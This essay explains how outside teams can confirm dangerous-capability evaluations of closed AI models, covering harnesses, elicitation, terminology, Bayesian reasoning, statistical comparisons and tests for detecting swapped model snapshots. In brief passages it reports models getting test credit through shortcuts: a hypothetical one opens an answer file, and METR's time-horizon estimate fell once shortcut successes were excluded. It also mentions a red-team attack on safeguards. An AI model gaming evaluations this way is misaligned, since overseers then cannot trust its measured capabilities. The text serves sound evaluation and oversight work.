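# Independent confirmation of dangerous-capability evaluations when weights and prompts are withheld

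## Dangerous-capability tests and what developers withhold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice develop a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks on its own, whether or not it would do so in ordinary use. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release, publish scores, and cite them as grounds for releasing a model, restricting it or adding protections. Many of these models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) private and others use the model through a service run by the developer or a hosting company. Developers often keep the test questions private too.

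Readers of such a score must rely mostly on the developer's word. Scientists usually address this problem through independent confirmation, meaning a second result that supports the same claim and would probably have come out differently if the claim were false, even if the first result was wrong. Whether an outsider can get such a result depends on what goes into the test and how much of it the developer will share.

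### From threat model to release decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice from an industry body of AI developers, bases assessments on a threat model. Developers and outside specialists work out who might do harm, by what steps, and where a model could help. They then choose a kind of test. The least demanding compares the new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough, to see whether the new one scores lower on the same benchmarks. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill, such as laboratory technique in biology, whose absence experts believe now stops people from causing the harm. The most demanding kind simulates a long stretch of the threat scenario and compares how often participants using the model succeed with how often others succeed without it.

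A harmless, invented example illustrates the remaining steps. Suppose a developer's threat model is that its new model will let anyone win a newspaper's weekly prize crossword, forcing the paper to end the competition. Experienced solvers tell the developer that most people get stuck on cryptic clues, where wordplay disguises the definition, so the test targets that bottleneck. For the tasks, a crossword setter writes 100 new puzzles and publishes none of them.

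The developer next picks a snapshot, which is one set of weights saved at one moment. A product name can cover several snapshots. If the developer tests the weights saved on 3 March and sells a later set under the same name in May, customers are using a model that nobody put through the test.

A model by itself only turns text into more text, so the developer tests it inside a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. The crossword harness shows the model the grid, lets it consult a dictionary, tracks the letters already in place and allows three attempts. Small differences in a harness can change a score a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session so that the relevant facts stayed in view. The configuration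 is the snapshot together with its settings, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), tools and safeguards (the filters, monitors and blocks around the model), as they were during the test.

The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance. The developer tries different instructions, more reasoning time and other tools, but may end up fitting the instructions to the same puzzles it will report on. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, recommends three separate sets as a starting point: a handful of items for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the settings are final. The crossword developer puts 4 puzzles in the exploratory set, 71 in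 the tuning set and 25 in the final one. With the first prompt, the model completes 30 per cent of the tuning puzzles. After two weeks of work on the prompt, the same unchanged model completes 62 per cent.

Scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows. OpenAI reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the budget in one of its cyber tests from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the top of the range. A score at one budget therefore doesn't establish the most a model can do.

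The scorer, which can be a rule, a program, another model or a person, decides whether an attempt succeeded. For crosswords, a short program compares the grid with the answer key. When answers are free text, testers often have a second language model mark them against a written scheme. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants testers to check a sample of those marks against human judgement.

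The model completes 15 of the 25 final puzzles, a score of 60 per cent. The developer had set its risk threshold at 50 per cent beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that a threshold is a predefined notion of risk that indicates when further action is warranted. The model's score is above the threshold, but its true rate may not be. For a score p on n puzzles, the usual approximation to a 95 per cent interval is p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), which here gives 60 ± 19, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 79 per cent.

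Suppose someone then reads the transcripts and finds that in three of the 15 successes the model had opened an answer file left in the test folder by mistake. Without those three, the score is 12 out of 25, or 48 per cent, which puts the model under the line, though the interval around 48 still extends well past 50. Corrections of this size do happen. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, the figure fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from shortcuts.

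Finally, the crossword developer decides whether to release the model as it stands, add a filter that refuses current prize puzzles, or hold the model back. Some real developers build in a safety margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company's framework that relies on "early warning evaluations", with an alert level that the company may adjust if progress is at risk of exceeding its safety buffer.

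If the developer publishes only "48 per cent, below threshold", outsiders cannot see the rise from 30 to 62 during tuning, the three discarded grids or the width of the interval. All three matter in judging whether the release was sensible.

### What stays secret, and why

Developers may hold back six things, and the reasons differ from one to the next.

- Weights. Whoever copies the file has the model, without having paid for the training and without the filters that the developer runs around it. That makes theft a commercial loss and a safety problem at once. An outsider can run most tests without the file, though, because access through a service is enough if the service really delivers the right snapshot.
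- Prompts and tasks. Here the main worry is contamination: questions, or close variants of them, find their way into the training data of a later model, which then scores well from memory. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk, and OpenAI tells evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks. Misuse is a worry too, since a well-made set of biology tasks doubles as a list of the steps that experts think hold novices back.
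- Answer keys. Contamination is worse with the key than with the questions alone, and a model that can browse may simply find a published key during the test. In a weapons-related test the correct answer may itself be the hazardous information.
- The harness. Much of the engineering may also go into the developer's products, which makes it a trade secret. A strong harness is useful to attackers as well: AISI's testers built one of their own to strengthen their attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards.
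- Safeguard settings. An exact account of what a filter catches is also an account of what it misses. Whether the safeguards were on or off during a test is a much less sensitive fact.
- Raw transcripts. These contain the prompts, any harmful answers the model gave, and often its intermediate reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a model of its own.

The transcripts are probably the most important of the six for an outsider to see, because cheating shows up there and seldom in the total scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its own past transcripts for cheating. Developers can still share material with selected outsiders when they withhold it from the public. OpenAI says that METR and Apollo, another outside evaluator, have had access to its models' reasoning traces in evaluations since GPT-5.

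That arrangement points to a weakness in several of these reasons. Contamination and misuse are good arguments against putting a test on the open web, but much weaker arguments against lending it to a few outsiders who are bound to keep it secret. Trade secrecy is an intermediate case, since companies often share secrets under contract but may not want to share them with an evaluator who also works for their rivals. A developer with feeble elicitation or badly made tasks could also give exactly the same reasons for silence as a developer with a careful test, and the two would look alike from outside. Elicitation is especially easy to leave vague because it is a body of work, not a file that someone can ask for. The review of company frameworks gave the company with the early-warning tests only half marks for justifying its elicitation, and asked for more detail on the exact set-up.

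Outside evaluators also withhold information. By February 2024, AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had said that it keeps the details of its methodology confidential to prevent the risk of manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them. Looking back on its first year, the institute added that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. A company that doubts the institute's score may therefore be no better placed to check it than the public is to check the company's. Test questions are also hard to keep private when the model is closed, because every question a tester sends through the developer's service reaches the developer's machines. Their secrecy then depends on what the tester and developer have agreed about logs.

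### Three ways to get a second result

An outside team that wants a second result has three options, which differ in how much of the original test they keep. A rerun uses the original test materials on the original snapshot. A new test on the same snapshot uses the outside team's own tasks and harness. A rebuild reconstructs the test from its published description, without the original materials, and may use the original model or another one.

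| | Team | Snapshot | Test materials | Harness | Scorer | What the outsider must be given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | New | Same | Same | Same | Same | The tasks, answer key, harness and scorer; access to the snapshot in its original configuration |
| New test on the same snapshot | New | Same | New | New | New | Access to the snapshot, with its settings and the state of its safeguards |
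| Rebuild | New | Same or different; must be stated | Reconstructed | Reconstructed | Reconstructed | A description detailed enough to work from; access to whichever model the team tests |

Rerunning the crossword test requires the setter's unprinted puzzles and the March weights (or a service that runs them). For a new test, a rival newspaper could commission its own puzzles and try them on the March weights. A rebuild requires only the published account from the developer, so the team could start immediately with any model on the market. It would learn about that model, but only indirectly about the March one.

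An outsider can also judge a result without running anything. In a record review, the outsider examines the original test's logs, methods and internal documents. Attestation addresses only whether the program that ran was the one the developer named. The hardware signs a statement identifying the exact program it has loaded, and others can check that statement.

### "Reproducible", "replicable" and the swap of 2020

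Scientists already have words for most of this, but they use them in opposite senses. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, traced the split. In the early 1990s, Jon Claerbout's seismology group at Stanford used "reproducible research" for work that came with its data and code, so that a colleague could regenerate the figures. Epidemiologists later reserved "replication" for a fresh study with fresh data. Other authors, some in computing, then swapped the two meanings.

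The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society that awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, joined the second camp in 2016. It drew on the international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, which defines repeatability as when the same operators measure the same thing with the same system over a short period, and reproducibility as when locations, operators and measuring systems differ. ACM used "reproducibility" for a result that a different team obtains with a different set-up, and "replicability", which the metrology vocabulary does not define, for one that a different team obtains with the original set-up. Barba objected that the metrology definitions do not settle which term to use, because when a colleague reruns someone's code, the operator and the computer change while the object of study stays the same, and metrologists could call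 that reproducibility too.

In 2020, on the advice of the National Information Standards Organization, ACM swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is now reproduced when a different team gets it with the same experimental set-up, using the author's artifacts, such as code, scripts and data. It is replicated when a different team gets it with a different set-up, using artifacts it developed completely independently. The change left some labels and names inconsistent with the definitions. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), the archived page for the old version, the label "different team, different experimental setup" now appears above a definition about reusing the author's artifacts. The Graphics Replicability Stamp Initiative, founded in 2016, still has "replicability" in its name although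 it checks what ACM now calls reproducibility, as *The State of Reproducibility Stamps for Visualization Research Papers* (2024) points out.

The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report that the US Congress called for, distinguishes the two terms by whether the same data are used. Reproducibility is "obtaining consistent results using the same input data" and the same computational steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. Replicability is obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same scientific question, each with its own data. Generalizability means that results hold in contexts or populations different from the original ones.

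These definitions fit tests of closed models badly. A rerun is reproduction under ACM's current definition. Under the National Academies' definitions, it is reproduction if the data are the prompts, but replication if the data are the model's answers, because outputs vary from run to run even at settings meant to remove randomness, so a rerun collects new answers. A new test on the same snapshot is closest to ACM's replication, except that the developer made the snapshot. A metrologist would more naturally call it reproducibility, because it measures the same object with a different instrument. A rebuild is replication under ACM's definition, and also under the National Academies' if it addresses the same question, but a rebuild on another company's model looks more like a test of generalizability.

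AI testing has no settled usage of its own for these terms. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked readers which terms the field should standardise. To assess a claim about one particular model, a reader first needs to know whether the second team tested the same snapshot, and neither "reproduced" nor "replicated" makes that clear. The table therefore uses plain names. "Rerun" and "new test on the same snapshot" by definition mean that the model is the same, and any report of a rebuild must state which model the team used.

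## What a second result can prove

When two teams test the same snapshot and get the same answer, either the claim is true or something misled both of them. How much the second result proves therefore depends on which mistakes the first team could have made, and on whether the second team was likely to repeat them.

### Which errors each check can expose

The developer in the crossword example could have gone wrong in at least seven ways.

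| Error | In the crossword test | Does a rerun expose it? | Does a new test on the same snapshot expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | The developer runs the test five times and publishes the lowest score | Yes | Perhaps, but the gap could have other causes |
| Chance | The model happens to have a bad run | Yes, with enough runs | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| Coding slip | A spreadsheet leaves out two completed grids | Yes | Perhaps, for the same reason |
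| Flawed tasks | Four clues have no fair solution | No | Yes |
| Weak elicitation | The prompt never tells the model that it may change an earlier answer | No | Yes, if the new team does better |
| Faulty scorer | The program rejects correct answers that contain a hyphen | No | Yes |
| Wrong threat model | Most entrants lose because they miss the deadline, whatever the clues | No | No |

A rerun exposes errors that lie outside the test materials. The second team receives the same puzzles, key and scoring program, so any errors in them recur. For example, a scorer that rejects hyphens will reject them again. This limits the entry for coding slips too. A rerun exposes a slip that someone made while running the test or adding up the results, but a bug in the harness recurs unless the second team happens to read the code. A rerun also misses part of the effect of chance. It shows how the model's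 answers vary from run to run, but only fresh puzzles show how much the result depended on which 25 puzzles the setter happened to write.

If a result was misreported, a rerun can show that the published number is wrong but not why. The textbook chapter *Replication Studies* likewise says that, in science generally, repeating a study closely can point out false claims that rest on fraud but cannot identify the fraud itself.

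Testing the model cannot show that the threat model is wrong. If entrants lose because they miss the deadline, a model that completes every grid changes little, and competent teams could agree for years on a score that has no bearing on the competition. Someone would have to study the entrants to find the error.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, Schmidt's *Shall We Really Do It Again?* (2009) lists five purposes of replication in the social sciences: to control for chance, for artefacts (such as a faulty thermometer) and for fraud, to see whether a result generalises, and to verify the underlying hypothesis. What the second team should change depends on the purpose. To control for chance, it recruits new participants and keeps everything else as close to the original as it can. To control for artefacts or fraud, it changes the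 setting and the measurements but keeps the participants' instructions and the recruitment method. To verify the hypothesis, it changes the instructions, the setting and the measurements together. Schmidt calls this last kind conceptual replication and the rest direct replication, and he treats the two as ends of a continuum.

His scheme needs some adjustment for AI tests because the snapshot is the only possible participant. Fresh runs of the same snapshot take the place of the fresh participants used in psychology. A rerun is then the narrowest kind of direct replication, and a new test on the same snapshot falls well towards the conceptual end of the scale.

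Psychologists disagree about whether it is more useful to repeat a test or to change it. *The Value of Direct Replication* (2014) argues that direct replication by several laboratories is the only way to verify that an effect is reliable. That may be right about reliability, but a scorer that wrongly rejects hyphens is also reliable, and every laboratory that uses it will get the same low score. Changing the test has a drawback too. In *Commentaries and Rejoinder*, two psychologists whose own effect had just survived a direct replication conceded that variations in procedure let original authors dismiss null results too easily. A changed test can contradict the original for more reasons than a rerun can, so agreement is stronger evidence but disagreement is harder to explain.

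### How far a second result should move the odds

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the result = odds before it × P(result if the claim is true) ÷ P(result if the claim is false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The ratio on the right, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the result favours the claim.

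Suppose a reader initially gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that the March snapshot can solve cryptic crosswords well enough to ruin the competition. Suppose also that the developer's test comes out positive 80 per cent of the time when a model has the capability and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. (All these numbers are invented.) The odds start at 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the odds to 1.71 and the probability to 0.63.

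If a second team also gets a positive result, using an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first team's, the odds rise by another factor of 4, to 6.86, and the probability reaches 0.87.

But suppose the second team borrowed the scorer and most of the puzzles, so that its result copies the first with probability 0.75 and is a fresh test otherwise. If the capability is real, the chance of a second positive after a first is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. If the capability is absent, it is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.80. The likelihood ratio is only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, and the probability that the capability is real rises only from 0.63 to 0.67.

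Developers often report that a dangerous capability is absent, so two negative results matter at least as much. Each negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Probability that the model has the capability, starting from 0.30 | After one result | After a second with independent errors | After a second that copies the first with probability 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
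| Negative results | 0.097 | 0.026 | 0.083 |

A reader who mistakes the copying check for an independent one will think the chance of a hidden capability is about 1 in 38, when it is about 1 in 12.

These calculations also make the definition of independent confirmation precise, by measuring the chance of a second positive if the claim is false and the first team has already got a positive. In the example, that chance is 0.20 for the independent team and 0.80 for the team that borrowed. Working for a different employer does not lower it if both teams use the same scorer.

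Even the borrowing team's check may be worth running, since it could contradict the first result. In this model it can do so only when it has acted as a fresh test, so a negative after a positive carries as much weight as one from the independent team and lowers the probability from 0.63 back to 0.30. But after a first positive, the borrowing team has only about an 11 per cent chance of getting a negative, compared with 42 per cent for the independent team.

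Repeating a test with the same instrument can sometimes support a hypothesis more than using a second, independent instrument. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or gives random results, and the experimenter doesn't know which. In one example, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. The sign that the instrument looks for is present 90 per cent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10 per cent if it is false. The instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive 20 per cent of the time. Two positives from the same instrument raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, whereas one positive from each of two independent instruments raises it to 0.77. Repetition helps more here because an unreliable instrument that seldom gives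 positives is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second positive is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

The exception is fairly narrow. Let r be the chance that the instrument is reliable and a the chance that a randomiser gives a positive. Two instruments do better whenever 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1, which is always true when the instrument is more likely than not to be reliable.

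The errors of broken capability tests are also seldom random. An answer file in the test folder helps the model every time, and a flawed scorer misses the same things each time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, raised this objection to the model and showed that varied evidence regains its advantage when unreliable sources are systematically biased. With a bias of that kind in the example above, one positive gives 0.65, a second from the same instrument leaves the figure at 0.65, and a second from another instrument raises it to 0.77. Claveau and Grenier note that varied evidence can still be at a disadvantage in Claveau's model, but only if the sources are very likely to be unreliable.

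*Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that both models treat an unreliable instrument's output as completely irrelevant to the question. Most poor capability tests are probably partly informative, with some good tasks and some bad ones. The models' exact figures are therefore not very trustworthy, but Claveau's model seems much more realistic than the randomiser model for errors built into the materials.

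In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a second positive result about a different matter can lower confidence in the hypothesis if people already distrust the source. Suppose the scorer is a language model, and it passes the snapshot first on cryptic clues and then on anagrams. If an unreliable scorer would pass nearly everything, and the tests are weak, the second pass mostly suggests that the scorer is unreliable.

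### Why a success proves more than a failure

The example assumed the test had the same error rate in both directions. In real tests the two rates differ more, because people can inspect a success. If a transcript shows the model solving a difficult grid clue by clue, without access to an answer file or lucky guesses, the model can do it. A transcript of a failure shows only that the model did not solve the grid with that prompt, toolset and budget.

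If reviewers read every apparent success and throw out the bad ones, the false-positive rate might drop to 1 per cent. Weak elicitation would then hardly damage a finding that a capability is present, but it would take away most of the value of a finding that the capability is absent. For example, assume the same starting probability of 0.30, a well-elicited test that finds a real capability 80 per cent of the time, and a weakly elicited one that finds it 40 per cent of the time. A success raises the probability to 0.97 on the strong test and 0.94 on the weak one. A failure lowers it to 0.08 on the strong test but only to 0.21 on the weak one.

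A success may not need confirmation from a second laboratory when anyone can see that it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of Otto von Guericke, who built the first vacuum pump in the 1650s. The pump was expensive and complicated, and his descriptions were probably not enough for anyone to build another. People accepted his results anyway, probably because large audiences had watched him get them.

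Failures are weakest as evidence when success is rare but attempts are easy to repeat. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 3 per cent of them will fail ten times in a row about 74 per cent of the time, yet someone who can try 100 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After ten failures in ten attempts, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the true success rate is 26 per cent.

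The asymmetry applies only to claims that a model can do something at all. One valid success does not show that the model passes half the puzzles, so a developer whose threshold is a success rate must still estimate that rate. Success on a practice task also does not show that the model would succeed on the real one.

When a first team reports that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a second team adds the most evidence by trying harder or using different methods to elicit it. It can write its own prompts, give the model other tools, and raise the budget until the score stops rising. If both teams stop at the same small budget, the second failure adds little evidence that the capability is absent.

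### Why a failed rebuild is hard to read

Suppose the developer reports that its model solves cryptic crosswords, and a team working from the published description cannot get the model to solve them. The original result may be wrong, or the team may have written a poor prompt, left out a tool the description never mentioned, or chosen harder puzzles.

The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in physics. In *The Seven Sexes* (1975), he argued that scientists whose results fail to replicate will say the second team did the experiment badly. They can keep saying so almost indefinitely, because experimentation is a skill and the only direct measure of whether someone exercised it properly is whether they got the right result. But the two sides disagree about what the right result is. Collins later named this circle the experimenter's regress.

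Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves. Feiten recounts it in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a teaching summary of Collins's chapter. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland claimed that a large aluminium bar was picking up about seven peaks a day. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and his own critics found fault with five. When Collins asked the scientists how they decided whom to believe, their reasons included the experimenter's personality, the size and prestige of the university, and nationality.

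Calibration, which means testing an instrument on a signal of known strength, helped to end the dispute. Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses into their bars and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors seemed at least as sensitive as his, and by 1975 most physicists accepted that he was wrong. In *Changing Order*, Collins (1985) argued that calibration need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse mimics a gravitational wave.

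The philosopher Allan Franklin was the fiercest critic of this account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his reply that scientists have rational ways to validate a result, such as checking their instruments and eliminating possible sources of error. Collins denies having argued that replication is impossible or that Weber's critics behaved irrationally. Both positions leave room for checks that don't depend on the disputed answer, but they differ over how far such checks can compel someone determined to resist.

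Elicitation is a skill in Collins's sense. The crossword developer spent two weeks on its prompt, and a newcomer with only the published description might well have stopped at the first version. Here too, the rebuilding team can calibrate its test by first running it on an older model that both sides agree can solve cryptic crosswords. If the test finds the ability there, blaming a failed replication on the team's incompetence becomes much less convincing. The developer can still object that a prompt that suits the older model doesn't suit the new one, which is the kind of reply Weber could have made but didn't.

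How much a failed rebuild should lower the probability that the capability is real depends on how often the rebuild would fail even if the original result were right. After the developer's positive result, that probability was 0.63. If the rebuild is as accurate as the original test and its errors are independent, its failure lowers the probability to 0.30. If the team is so inexperienced that it would fail 70 per cent of the time when the capability is real and 95 per cent when it isn't, its failure lowers the probability only to 0.56.

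Several failed replications can add up to strong evidence against a result, even if each is weak evidence alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Earp and Trafimow in which an admirer of a researcher starts with odds of 50 to 1 that a result is true. One failed replication with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 halves the odds to 25 to 1. After ten failures, with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, the odds are 0.54 to 1, and the admirer thinks the result is more likely false than true. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the ten failures have separate causes. If all ten teams left out the same unpublished tool, their failures together are little more evidence than one team's failure would be.

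Sometimes the two sides have measured different things. The encyclopedia also describes the "Mozart effect", the supposed benefit of Mozart's music to spatial ability. When later studies failed to find it, Frances Rauscher, who first reported the effect, replied that her claim covered only spatio-temporal processes and that those studies had measured spatial recognition. A reply like this can be an evasion, but it can also reveal an unstated assumption that both sides can then test.

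### When two scores agree

Much of the above treats a result as either positive or negative, but most evaluations produce a score. Suppose an outside team writes 25 crosswords of its own, and the March snapshot completes 10, or 40 per cent. The developer had first reported 60 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the scores fall on opposite sides, so the second appears to refute the first.

To check, the team should calculate an interval for the difference between the scores. For scores p₁ and p₂ on n₁ and n₂ puzzles, the usual approximation to a 95 per cent interval is:

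(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The estimated gap between the two scores is 20 ± 27 percentage points. The true gap could be anything from 47 points in the developer's favour to 7 points the other way, so the outside team has neither confirmed nor refuted the developer's score.

To judge whether two scores differ, it is better to calculate an interval for the difference between them. People often check whether the scores' separate intervals overlap, which can miss a real gap. If the developer's model completes 30 of 50 puzzles and the outsiders' run completes 20 of 50, the separate intervals overlap, running from 46 to 74 percent and from 26 to 54 percent. But the interval for the difference runs from 1 to 39 percentage points. It excludes zero, which is fair evidence of a real gap.

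How many runs would be enough? Suppose the teams want to tell a true success rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent, with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is there. With p̄ as the average of the two rates, the standard formula for the number of runs in each team's test is:

n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

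Distinguishing a 30 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one takes about 42 runs in each evaluation, assuming a 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. Distinguishing 50 per cent from 60 takes about 390 runs in each, which few teams could manage if every run is a long task that a person must review.

Failing to find a difference does not establish agreement, since a test with too few runs can miss a real difference. Teams that want to claim agreement should first state how large a gap they would tolerate, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points either way and true rates near 60 per cent, each team needs about 185 runs, even if the two scores are identical.

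These formulas assume that the runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same puzzle usually are not. A hundred runs made up of ten attempts at each of ten puzzles measure performance on those ten puzzles much better than performance on cryptic crosswords in general. If the correlation between attempts at the same puzzle is 0.5, the hundred runs give about as much information about cryptic crosswords in general as one attempt at each of 18 different puzzles would.

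A clear gap between two results means different things depending on the kind of check. In a faithful rerun, the true difference should be zero, so a gap points to misreporting, a mistake, or a service that did not deliver the original model snapshot or settings. In a new test on the same snapshot, some true difference is almost certain, because two teams rarely write equally hard questions. An outside team's score of 40 per cent could then reflect the same ability as the developer's 60 per cent. To find out how much of the gap comes from difficulty, both teams can also run their tests on the same older model and compare how much the new model improves on it in each test.

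## Rerunning the same test on the same model snapshot

A gap between a developer's score and an outsider's rerun points to an error only if the outsider repeated the same test. This is hard to be sure of with a closed model, because the outsider sends the original questions to a service and sees only the text it returns. That text may differ because the computation varies between requests, because the service now runs another snapshot, or because the outsider's harness or budget differs from the developer's. Researchers have measured all of these effects, though mostly on models with public weights, where they can load a copy and know what the answers should look like.

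### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable one. Identical requests often produce different text even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token and the text should be the same every time.

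The underlying reason is that computers round. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The order of additions can therefore change the result slightly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that repeating the same multiplication on the same chip gives the same result to the last bit every time. It therefore rejects the common explanation among engineers that results vary because the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order.

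A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other customers are using it at that moment. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which slightly changes the token probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one is chosen, and all the later text follows from that choice.

The company measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. Its engineers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the engineers rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten software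 was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers on a smaller Qwen model, even after some optimisation.

A developer could offer outsiders a mode like this, though a different chip or software version might still change the text. Without such a mode, comparing answers word for word is useless as a check. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this comparison in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, using two small public models and always taking the most probable token. Across 100 queries, the text from commercial services never exactly matched what the researchers generated on their own machines.

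Scores vary less between runs than the text of the answers does. All 1,000 answers would have scored the same on a test that asked only for Feynman's date of birth, because they diverged only after giving it. Runs can diverge more on long tasks, but many of the outcomes are still stable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports GPT-5's results on tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

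Only the tasks with mixed results add noise to a rerun. If a model attempts each of n tasks k times, and succeeds on task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of its overall score from one run of the test to the next is:

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ (kn²)

Suppose a test has 60 tasks, of which the model always passes 20, always fails 20 and passes the other 20 half the time. With one attempt at each task, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between two teams' scores is about ±10 percentage points. The formula for two separate sets of tasks would give ±18. With six attempts at each task, which is METR's practice, the interval shrinks to about ±4. A rerun can therefore expose fairly small discrepancies, as long as both teams publish results for each task, not just a total.

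### Which model is answering?

Many companies sell access to the same public model, and some alter it without telling customers. They may quantize it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or add a watermark to its text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that an outsider can use to detect such changes from the text alone. It works like this:

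1. The auditor collects completions of the same prompts from a trusted reference copy of the model and from the service, with the same settings.
2. For each pair of completions of the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which both have the same token.
3. The auditor averages these counts for pairs within the reference sample (R), pairs within the service's sample (S) and pairs that take one completion from each (C), then calculates R + S − 2C. This is an estimate of a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy.
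4. To see how large a distance could arise by chance, the auditor shuffles all the completions into two random groups and recalculates, many times over. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the service is not running the reference model as it stands.

As an invented example, suppose two completions from the reference agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two completions from the service. If the models are the same, a mixed pair, with one completion from each, should also agree at about 12 positions, and the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If mixed pairs agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

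The researchers tested the method on models they had altered themselves. Using 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, 50-token completions and an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4 per cent for detecting quantization and watermarking. It also detected retraining more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 extra examples, even when those examples were computer code and the prompts still came from Wikipedia. It always detected the replacement of one model by a quite different one, but detected only about 75 per cent of replacements for some pairs within Meta's Llama family of public models.

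They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Eleven failed. Some were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that he did the work in his Stanford role.

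Two services can produce different distributions of text and still have similar abilities. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' output distributions explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the gap between their scores. The method can also compare only whether answers are correct, in which case it detects only differences in accuracy. Rerunning a capability test is therefore a crude check of whether the model is the same, and it can miss a swap between two models with similar scores.

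Closed models are harder to audit because the auditor has no reference copy. Outsiders can still compare a reseller with the developer's own service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for unofficial resellers and found that, on mathematics and science questions, the text from one reseller's "GPT-5" differed statistically from the official model's. It warns that passing the test would not have proved that the reseller was serving the real model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends audits of this kind to 16 models, including several from the Claude and GPT families. Both need a reference service that everyone accepts as genuine, so they cannot check whether the developer's own service runs the snapshot that the developer tested.

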